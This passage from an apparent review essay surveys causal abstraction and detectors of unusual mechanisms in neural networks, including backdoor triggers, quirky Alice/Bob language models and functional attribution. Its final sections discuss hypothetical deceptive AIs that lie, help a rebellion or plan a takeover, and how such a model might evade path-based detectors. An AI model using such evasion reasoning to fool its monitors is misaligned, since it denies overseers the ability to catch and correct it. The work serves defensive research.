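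Asiaee's remedy is to state which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then compute an interval that stays valid no matter how often someone checks it. Researchers can focus their tests on likely failures, as long as they reweight the results to match the stated population. A version of the interval that adapts to the observed variance needs far fewer runs when nearly every swap succeeds.

In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognizes handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, the simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify an accuracy of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 using the simpler bound. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. The explanation was the same both times, so a certificate of accuracy means little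 unless it specifies the interventions.

Asiaee also certified circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. Restoring 13 heads recovered at least 95% of the behavior, which took 357 runs to establish. Restoring just the three main heads also passed, after 840 runs. Both claims are about averages over many prompts, so they don't establish whether the circuit explains any particular output. Asiaee says the method can't show whether an abstraction captures the right causal structure.

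### Learning the simpler model without a hypothesis

We can guess a plausible algorithm for two-digit addition, but we may have no idea where to start for a network that predicts how proteins fold. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the simpler model from the network's activity. They assume that many neurons influence one another through a few hidden factors, and prove that a model of those factors alone is a causal abstraction of the neurons.

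The factors must also be identifiable, since we could otherwise split one factor into two without changing anything we can measure. Saulus and colleagues assume that each factor has two "anchor" neurons, one that feeds only that factor and one that only that factor influences. The pattern of connections between neurons then determines how each factor connects to them, except for how we number the factors. It doesn't determine a factor's values, which we could relabel in any one-to-one way without changing how the neurons behave. If each factor is a linear function of the neurons that feed it, we can only rescale its values and shift them by a constant.

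In simulations where a factor's values should be recoverable up to a linear rescaling, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. The researchers also trained five small networks to tell whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and learned three factors from each network's 96 neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that allows for nonlinear relationships. Irrelevant properties, such as divisibility by 7, scored at most 0.14.

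The method requires the correct number of factors in advance, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a large network. The OR circuit shows a further difficulty for anomaly detection. H2 is 0 on every trusted input, so the trusted activity alone gives no evidence that a tampering factor exists. Experimenters could reveal it by setting H2 themselves, but they would have to know to try. The weak result for divisibility by 3 is hard to interpret, because the method may have missed a factor that was there, or the networks may have learned a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million.

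## When several mechanisms fit the same trusted inputs

More than one account of a network's mechanism may fit everything we measured, even when we have full access to the network and can compute any path effect exactly. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this with a model small enough to check by hand. The model has two inputs, X1 and X2. An internal variable X3 copies X1, the output X5 copies X3, and X2 has no effect on the output. We consider only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

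The proposed abstraction is a chain, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, in which each variable copies the one before it. If we align Y1 with X1, Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, the chain describes the model correctly. If we instead align Y1 with X2, the chain wrongly treats X2 as the cause of the output. The post tests this second alignment by intervening on the middle variable. On (0,0), setting X3 to 1 in the model gives X2 = 0, X3 = 1 and X5 = 1, and setting Y2 to 1 in the chain also gives 0, 1, 1. The other cases with equal inputs match too, so on those inputs the wrong alignment passes as a valid causal abstraction. It fails only when the inputs differ. On (1,0), the chain predicts 0, 0, 0, but the model gives 0, 1, 1.

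One could object that the abstraction is valid when the inputs are always equal, because it never makes a wrong prediction on such inputs. The post's author replies that people study how a network computes so they can predict what it will do on other inputs. For example, someone who finds that a network adds its two inputs can predict its answer for any pair of numbers. A commenter suggested attaching the condition "x₁ = x₂" to the explanation. The author agreed that this would make the predictions correct, but did not accept that it would make the explanation good.

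The author is right about this, though the example depends on which interventions the test allows. If we also set X2 to 1 on (0,0) and leave X1 alone, the chain predicts an output of 1 and the model outputs 0. This extra intervention works here because X1 and X2 are separate variables and we know which is which. The author expects no easy fix for the puzzle but doesn't argue the point.

Another comment on the post generalizes the problem. For any explanation that fits a finite set of inputs, the network could have an extra input variable that it ignores on that whole set but that changes its output on the next input. The explanation would pass every test on the original set and then fail on the new one. The author agreed, found this unsurprising, and thought researchers should work out which assumptions would rule such cases out.

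### A diamond that is present and a diamond that is visible

Suppose a network reports whether the diamond is safe. Let P be 1 if the diamond is present and V be 1 if the cameras show a diamond. P and V are equal on every trusted input. There are 16 rules for computing a yes-or-no answer from P and V, and four of them fit the trusted inputs.

| Rule for answering "safe" | Trusted: P = 0, V = 0 | Trusted: P = 1, V = 1 | Lights off: P = 1, V = 0 | Tampering: P = 0, V = 1 |
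|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P and V | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P or V | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the network has a separate internal signal for each property, we can set the signals one at a time to see which one affects the answer. To learn which rule the network uses, we also need to know which property each signal represents. We can't tell this from the trusted inputs, because both signals are 1 on those with a diamond and 0 on the rest. So even if patching shows that only the first signal affects the answer, we don't know whether that signal represents "present" or "visible".

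If the first signal is V, a tampered input gets its answer through the same signal and path as every trusted input with a diamond, so it would pass the path criteria of profile matching, sufficiency and exclusion. This problem didn't arise in the earlier OR circuit because we knew that H1 meant "diamond present".

The number of rules that fit grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations. If the trusted inputs cover 1,000 of them, a rule can give either answer on each of the other 24, so 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million, agree on every trusted input.

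### Many algorithms for one network

Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in very small networks that compute Boolean functions, where they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They asked whether a behavior has only one circuit, whether a circuit has only one interpretation, whether only one algorithm aligns with the network, and whether an algorithm aligns with only one part of it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) summarize the result as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits.

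The earlier task with four objects shows how this can happen. In one model, B1 records whether the left pair matches, B2 records whether the right pair matches, and the output is "true" if B1 and B2 agree. In another, D1 records whether the left pair matches, D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2, so D1 has no effect on the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) show in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that we can translate the second model into the first without losing information, because comparing D1 with D2 recovers B2.

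So the left pair's variable does nothing in one description but is essential in the other. But changing B1 alone in the first model corresponds to changing D1 and D2 together in the second, so which description we prefer depends on which changes we count as a single intervention. Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. The requirement becomes trivial if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, so some rule has to restrict the mappings.

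### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of a layer's values. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some information in networks does seem to be encoded nonlinearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under interventions that swap values between inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

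1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a layer's state identifies the input, so a complicated enough function can compute any variable in any algorithm from that state. The third means that the function can also turn the result of a swap into a state that produces the predicted answer. The network therefore only has to supply the information, because the alignment function computes the algorithm's variables.

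Sutter and colleagues then trained such alignments, using a small reversible network in place of the rotation. On the four-object task, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but the nonlinear alignments were nearly perfect in every layer. They reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of alignment. The theorem guarantees that an alignment exists, but training can fail to find it, and it probably failed here because the reversible network was too small.

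They also tested the name task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task. With random weights, models of every size aligned perfectly with an algorithm that checks the order of the names. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex alignment was nearly perfect throughout training. The accuracy of linear alignments followed the model's own performance more closely.

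A perfect score from a flexible alignment is therefore weak evidence about the network. But the alignments failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names absent from the training data. The alignments had generalized to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out set would have missed the problem. For the vault, we should test an alignment on kinds of scene we didn't use to find it.

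### A dispute over patching directions

Rotations can mislead too. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the example of a network that copies a number x through three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so x reaches it only through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

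Suppose x is 1 and we patch in values from a run where x is 5. Patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. But patching along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally gives the hidden values (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the difference in h₁ between the two runs has changed h₂ from 0 to 2. An experimenter who saw only the output would think that this direction carried x.

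Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find two directions that each seemed to encode which name comes first in the name task. One was in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant, and the other was in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the output of the next set of weights. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's average preference for the right name (100% removes the preference entirely) and how often the model switched names.

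| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Model switched names |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared, which they took as a sign of an "interpretability illusion". The residual direction kept most of its effect, and they considered it faithful to the model's computation.

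Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label "illusion". They applied the removal test to h₃, the direction that everyone agreed was correct, and it failed too. The output weights also map part of h₃ to zero, and without that part the patch raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. They also thought that a direction that switches the name 4.2% of the time captured no relevant structure. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could succeed just by returning the other fact's answer.

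Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. They argued that such a rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix different components. They also defended their measure, arguing that three components that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer. The conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) lists Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, as an author.

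Later work supplies a better test than the one they argued over. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. If we split a state into perpendicular parts and patch them one at a time, their separate effects sum to that of the whole-state patch. This is exact in a linear network and approximate in others. In the three-unit network, the effects are:

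| Direction patched | Change in output |
|---|---|
| h₃ | +4 |
| h₁ and h₂ combined equally | +4 |
| h₁ minus h₂ | −4 |
| Whole state | +4 |

The misleading direction has an effect because the patch leaves its opposite out. In an ordinary run the two cancel.

A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Both learned directions in GPT-2 have inflated effects by this standard. One has an effect of 46.7%, compared with −8% for the whole, and the other has 140.7%, compared with 123.6%. The residual direction may still be right, but its high score is weaker evidence for it than it seemed. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most such excesses to the training objective. They tested six small models on a sentiment task, using the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the total effect. Directions trained to make the new answer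 as likely as possible had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the directions to match the total effect instead.

### Asking authors to state their assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that these disputes arise because researchers make causal claims without stating what would have to be true for the claims to follow. A patch that changes the output shows that the patch matters. It identifies a mechanism only under further assumptions, which they list by method:

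- **Activation patching** assumes that the chosen components account for all the causal paths, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel path, and that the output measure captures the behavior of interest.
- **Causal abstraction** assumes that the correspondence between the network and the simpler model survives intervention, and that the search found a real alignment and not a statistical artifact.

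In one review of ten papers, none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a score such as faithfulness or alignment accuracy as if it established the causal claim, and three did so in part. The other two were about how such methods fail.

A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they were unlikely to have seen one even if it existed. Between 19 and 26 of the papers appeared to give a score in place of an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders. The ten-paper audit did search the main texts, but only one person coded it and the papers were not a random sample.

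Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and number its assumptions. They also want authors to test or stress each core assumption, or say what would count against it, and to explain what changes if one fails. This advice is sensible and would have shortened the subspace dispute. Yet neither list includes an assumption about the range of inputs, which the equal-inputs puzzle depends on. A claim about the vault should also state that the trusted inputs separate the reasons we care about.

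### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

Sun and Toneva try to avoid choosing one explanation by asking whether two models share an interpretation, without having to specify it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those models, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer with a score called congruity.

The score is computed using altered copies of each model, made by changing components outside the circuit for the task. It depends on how often a model's internal states are closer to those of its own copy than to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. If the two models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own copy about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If each is always closer to its own copy, the score is 0.

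They tested this on deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name task, where earlier researchers had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models, average congruity was 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

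Another experiment compares two tasks within GPT-2, which is closer to comparing trusted and new inputs. Sun and Toneva measured how much predicting the next token resembles identifying parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and the punctuation that ends sentences. We could similarly compare a group of suspicious inputs with a group of trusted ones, but the method needs many inputs and a known circuit, so we can't use it to judge a single output. It also can't solve the equal-inputs puzzle. If one network stores P and another stores V in the same place, their internal states are identical on every trusted input, so we can't distinguish them by measuring congruity on those inputs.

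### What would narrow the choice

The most direct remedy is to vary the trusted inputs more. Suppose we turn off the lights with the diamond in place, and the network still correctly answers "safe". This rules out "V" and "P and V", leaving "P" and "P or V". To separate those, we need an input with tampering, which the trusted set normally leaves out. People could stage a theft, put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, and check that the network reports the diamond missing. But the network might just have learned to recognize photographs, and a better fake could still fool it. Each staged trick rules out some explanations, but the extra-input construction from the forum shows that no finite number of tricks rules out all the rest.

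Restricting alignments to rotations prevents the extreme failures that Sutter and colleagues found, but it can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. They recommend deciding case by case whether to apply the restriction. It doesn't help to separate P from V, because either could be stored as a direction.

Preferring simpler explanations would rule out "P and V" and "P or V", but it wouldn't decide between "P" and "V", which are equally simple. V may even be easier to compute for a network that works from camera images, and then this preference would lead us to the wrong explanation. Researchers also have no agreed way to trade simplicity against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who trained classifiers to read information from networks debated the same trade-off and never settled it.

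The last option is to limit the claim to a stated domain. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines an abstraction as holding only relative to a specified set of environments and interventions. An explanation of the vault network would then apply only when P = V. A monitor could flag the tampered input for violating this condition, but it would also flag the harmless input with the lights off. To check the condition, the monitor would have to measure P separately from V, which nobody can learn to do from inputs on which the two never differ.

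## How well detectors of unusual mechanisms work

A detector only has to give higher scores to inputs that the network handles in an unusual way. It doesn't have to find the right explanation of the network. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. If two anomalous inputs score 3 and 5 and two normal ones score 1 and 4, the anomalous input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

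### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and by a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. In another task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob answers "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". Bob's rule is often right in this task, so the same correct answer can come from either Alice's method or Bob's.

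The researchers fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions only, because those were the ones people could check. The detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. At each layer, they trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) to predict the model's answer. They then measured the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the probes' outputs on a new question were from their average on Alice's easy questions, relative to the usual spread. This gave an AUROC of 0.95. But every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by noticing the name.

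Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder by using 16 names for each role. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with other names. They used three main kinds of measurement:

- **Activations:** the model's internal state at each layer.
- **Effects on the answer:** how much the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if an attention head's output were replaced by its average. They estimated this for each head with attribution patching.
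- **Effects on a probe:** a similar estimate of how much changing earlier components would disrupt a probe that predicts the model's answer.

The second kind resembles profile matching, but it uses each head's total effect instead of the effect along each path. The table shows the detectors' average AUROCs when they scored each input by how isolated it was from its nearest trusted neighbors.

| Measurement | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
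|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects on the answer | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects on a probe | 0.852 | 0.737 |

### Results by task

These averages combine tasks with very different results. The next table gives the mean and best AUROC among detectors that saw only trusted inputs before the test.

| Task | Mistral mean | Mistral best | Llama mean | Llama best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
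| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
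| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

We can only identify the best detector for a task after seeing the results, so someone facing an unknown anomaly should expect a score closer to the mean.

Some of the low scores have causes other than weak detectors. Llama apparently never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the science, hemisphere and implication tasks, so there was little to detect (though the paper is inconsistent about implication). In the science task, over 99% of the easy answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false", so even normal test questions looked unusual. But Llama did learn Bob's rules for populations and sentiment, where the best detectors still reached only 0.58 and 0.74, respectively.

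Some of the high scores are suspect too. Mistral hardly learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the best detector separated the two roles almost perfectly. The detector may have been responding to the kind of name in the prompt rather than to a different way of calculating the answer.

The most relevant test uses questions where Alice and Bob agree, because the answer then doesn't show which rule produced it. The Mistral detectors in the first table scored between 0.84 and 0.86 on these questions, slightly better than on questions where the two disagree, so they weren't just detecting wrong answers.

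EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind this work, developed its methods on Mistral and held Llama back to test them. It called the Llama results discouraging because Llama, though less quirky than Mistral, was still clearly quirky. Detection worked well where the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, and Llama's were closer together. Replacing raw activations with features from a sparse autoencoder made little difference. The group then gave the work lower priority, pending a substantially new approach.

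### When estimated effects help

Detectors that use estimated effects sometimes work where detectors that use activations fail. On Mistral's implication task, with the same scoring rule and all layers combined, the AUROC was 0.513 using activations and 0.957 using effects on the answer. On Llama's sentiment task, it was 0.488 using activations and 0.741 using effects on a probe. Johnston and colleagues found that the reverse, where activations worked but effects were no better than chance, was much less common. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of an activation detector and an effect detector correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.97 for two detectors that both used activations.

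This suggests that combining activations and effects should help, but simple combinations didn't improve average performance. In an earlier post about Mistral, EleutherAI reported that joining the two into one list lowered the AUROC on the implication task to 0.468, from 0.908 with effects alone. The activations may have outweighed the effects because there were many more of them. Averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.909.

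None of these detectors measured effects along paths. The estimates were also based on changing one head at a time and assumed a linear response, so they could miss redundant heads and thresholds.

The same post describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring paths. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and used edge attribution patching to estimate the effect of changing what one component sends to another. In several tasks, a connection between the MLPs in layers 30 and 31 played a large role in switching between Alice's and Bob's behavior. Patching attention heads couldn't have found this connection. But the method needs matching examples of Bob's behavior, so it can't detect anomalies nobody has seen.

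### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues call their weight-based method functional attribution. In full, it works as follows:

1. Split the trusted inputs into a group that guides changes to the weights and a group for comparison.
2. Change the weights slightly, combining a push toward lower loss on the first group, a pull back toward the original weights and some random noise.
3. Record the loss on each comparison input and each new input, treating the model's original answers as correct.
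4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times for a language model or 2,000 times for an image classifier.
5. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each comparison input.
6. Combine the correlations, for example by averaging them, and flag the new input if the result is low.

Suppose the losses on a trusted input over four steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 on a new input have a correlation of 1 with these, even though they are twice as large. Losses of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 have a correlation of 0 with the trusted losses.

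Keenan and colleagues expect this to work because a hidden mechanism mustn't disturb normal behavior, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect the trusted loss. They checked this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, ranking directions of change by how sharply the trusted loss curves along them. The top 208 directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for normal inputs, but it took the top 1,605 to reach 90% for backdoored inputs. The argument is much weaker if the unwanted mechanism uses the same weights as the normal one, which Christiano expected to be true of honest and strategic answers.

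### Results on planted triggers

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = (fall in attack success rate − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

If the attack's success rate or the model's accuracy rises, its fall counts as zero. A defense that cuts the attack's success rate from 98% to 8% while lowering accuracy from 93% to 89% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. Rejecting a normal image counts as a mistake, so a detector can't get a high rating by flagging everything.

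Functional attribution had an average DER of 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the next best defense. Those attacks put triggers in 5% of the training images. With triggers in only 0.1%, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the next best defense scored 0.59. The best version used a measure of agreement that also penalizes differences in the size of the losses. Averaging ordinary correlations instead gave 0.89. Each detector used the threshold that gave it the highest DER, which nobody could choose in practice without knowing which images had triggers.

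Keenan and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to reply with a fixed hostile phrase if a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Functional attribution detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best activation-based method and 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. An attacker can train a model to evade activation-based detectors, but functional attribution still had an AUROC of 1.000 on a model trained this way.

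The language results are weak evidence about detecting outputs that look normal, because anyone reading the hostile reply would notice it. The image tests are more relevant, since the backdoored classifier gives a label it also gives to ordinary images. Keenan and colleagues also scored 1.0 on the quirky addition task, where both roles answer "True" or "False". However, their test questions were as difficult as the trusted ones, and the version of the method they used could compare test inputs with each other. Johnston and colleagues' best detectors also reached 1.00 on addition, with harder questions and new names, so Keenan and colleagues' score doesn't show that functional attribution is better.

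The method takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this method only on the inputs it flags.

### Detectors that use causal structure

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a known mechanism helps predict when a language model will be wrong. They used distributed alignment search to find where the language model represents a variable from a simpler model of the task. They then copied the variable's value from a new input into runs on inputs the language model had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as expected from the simpler model, they predicted that the language model's answer to the new input was correct.

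This method did best in 8 of 10 tests where the inputs differed from the original ones. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged whether a price lay within a given range. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the method predicted whether the model's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.627 for a probe on the last token's activations and 0.631 for the model's own confidence. This result is encouraging for causal methods, but the method requires a known mechanism and predicts only correctness. An anomaly detector should flag a model that reaches the right answer in an unusual way, but these tests would count that case as a success.

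In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues looked for mistakes in written reasoning. For each step, they built a graph of estimated influences between internal features and trained a classifier on summaries of the graph, such as how densely connected it was. On arithmetic, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best alternative and about 0.54 for probes on activations. Despite this high AUROC, catching 95% of the wrong steps meant also flagging 37% of the correct ones.

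The classifier learned from labeled mistakes, and the signs of a mistake differed between kinds of task. Relying on it to detect a new mechanism would therefore require further evidence. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) similarly uses the structure of such graphs to classify answers as faithful or unfaithful to retrieved documents.

### Similar activations, shared weights and shared paths

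To compare the three notions of sameness, we add a third signal, H3, to the OR circuit. H3 is 1 when there is a moth on the vault wall, but its weight is 0, so it doesn't affect the output. As in the earlier weighted version of the circuit, the weight on H2 has nine times the variance of either the weight on H1 or the threshold. The weight on H3 has the same variance as the weight on H2. The table compares each input with the ordinary one, which has a diamond and no moth.

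| New input | Distance between activations | Correlation between losses | Distance between path profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, no moth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond and moth | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Camera tampered | 1.41 | 0.22 | 1.41 |

All three measures separate the tampered input from the ordinary one, but only path effects are unaffected by the moth. Activations differ because the network encodes the moth, even though it doesn't use that information. The losses differ because changing the weight on H3 would make the output depend on the moth. Functional attribution therefore measures what an output would depend on if the weights were slightly different, as well as what it depends on now.

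Each notion can also miss a real change. A difference that determines the answer may be small compared with ordinary variation in activations, which could explain the poor result on Mistral's implication task. Two mechanisms can use mostly the same weights but carry different information through them, so their losses may change together. Path effects can miss causes that work only in combination, or mechanisms that share a path because the graph is too coarse.

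No study appears to have compared all three on the same models. Johnston and colleagues compared activations with the estimated effects of heads, and Keenan and colleagues compared dependence on weights with activations. Neither group measured path-specific effects. A fair comparison would use the quirky models with varied names, include questions where Alice and Bob agree, and add harmless changes like the moth to measure false alarms.

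### What the tests take for granted

In the tests of anomaly detectors, researchers deliberately trained the unusual behavior into the model, and the language models had at most 12 billion parameters. Johnston and colleagues warn that performance could fall to chance on realistic tasks, since it already varied so much between simple ones. Anomalies might be easier or harder to detect in larger models, and a comparison of Mistral with Llama doesn't show which, because the two differ in more than size.

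The detectors also depend on the model having used acceptable mechanisms on the trusted inputs. Keenan and colleagues tested small violations of this condition by adding backdoored images to the trusted set. When 1% of the set contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.988, and at 5% it fell to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference. A few bad examples therefore do limited damage, but if the unwanted mechanism produced most of the trusted outputs, all three kinds of detector would treat it as normal.

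## Whether the same mechanism guarantees good behaviour

Suppose a detector could tell us with certainty that a new output came from the usual mechanism. To conclude that the output is good, we would still need an argument like this:

1. The model behaved well on the trusted set.
2. It did so by an acceptable mechanism.
3. It used the same mechanism on the new input.
4. That mechanism also gives good results on the new input.
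5. Therefore, the new output is good.

Premises 3 and 4 would be enough by themselves. The trusted set matters because it is our evidence for premise 4, and that evidence is weak if the model behaved well for a bad reason. The path criteria and the detectors mostly concern premise 3, so the others need separate support.

### What good behavior on the trusted set establishes

If new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, sampling gives a fairly strong guarantee. A behavior that occurs on 3 inputs in a million has a 5% chance of never appearing in a trusted set of a million. As Xu explained to Filan (2023), a detector can flag every mechanism that the trusted set doesn't contain. It would catch an AI that does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, without a prior example. False alarms should occur on about one input in a million, because the trusted set would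 contain most harmless mechanisms more common than that.

The guarantee doesn't extend to new kinds of input, and it depends on people recognizing bad behavior when they see it. A former ARC researcher doubts that a trusted set can be both diverse enough to be useful and free of misbehavior. A model with bad intentions might already be doing small harmful things that nobody notices.

### One bad goal behind good and bad behavior

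Christiano imagines a model trained to predict videos whose actual goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. On the trusted set, it predicts accurately in order to survive. Once deployed, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. Critics object that it acts for the same reason both times, which is to get the most paperclips. A detector that tolerates new situations, as a useful one must, might therefore tolerate the rebellion too.

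Christiano replies that different variables drive the model's answers in the two cases. On the trusted set, the answers vary because the model's beliefs vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. During the rebellion, they vary because of its strategy. Replacing the decision with the constant "tell the truth" would change nothing on the trusted set, so an explanation with this replacement can still account for all the trusted behavior. That explanation would not account for the lie, so ARC's rule would flag the lie.

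Path effects would show this too, if the graph has a separate variable for the decision to lie. Let B be 1 if the model believes the diamond is there, let D be 1 if it decides to lie, and suppose it answers "safe" if either is 1, as in the OR circuit. On trusted inputs D is always 0, so the answer "safe" comes through B. When the model lies about a missing diamond, the whole effect comes through D. But if the graph's only internal variable were "the answer that leads to the most paperclips", the honest answer and the lie would take the same path, so the critics are right at that level of description.

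Filan raised a similar case, in which an AI plans to take over on day 50 and checks every day whether that day has come. If training ends on day 40, the check gives the same result throughout training. Xu would flag the first input that changes the result, without needing to know what the AI does next. But many harmless things also stay constant during training. For example, a model trained before 2024 will eventually see the date 2024 for the first time. As with the moth, the new date would not show up in the path effects unless it affected the output.

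In the comments under Christiano's post, Varma suggested that a model that had read about the method might let deceptive reasoning influence its trusted outputs too. Christiano wasn't sure he understood the example, and replied with the case where the model always decides to tell the truth. His reply depends on the decision never varying on the trusted set. Suppose instead that D is 1 on 10% of trusted inputs, always when the diamond is there. Nobody would notice, because the answer "safe" is correct. D would then have an effect of 1 on some trusted inputs, so the exclusion test would no longer flag a later lie. The sufficiency test still would, because B alone accounts for every trusted answer but for none of the lie. To evade that test, the model would have to make its strategy responsible for some of the answers people approved.

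Detecting the lie also helps only if people can respond in time. Christiano suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input, but notes that this may not be enough if even a brief shutdown would be catastrophic or people can't judge the input after the detector flags it.

### Whether a good mechanism stays good

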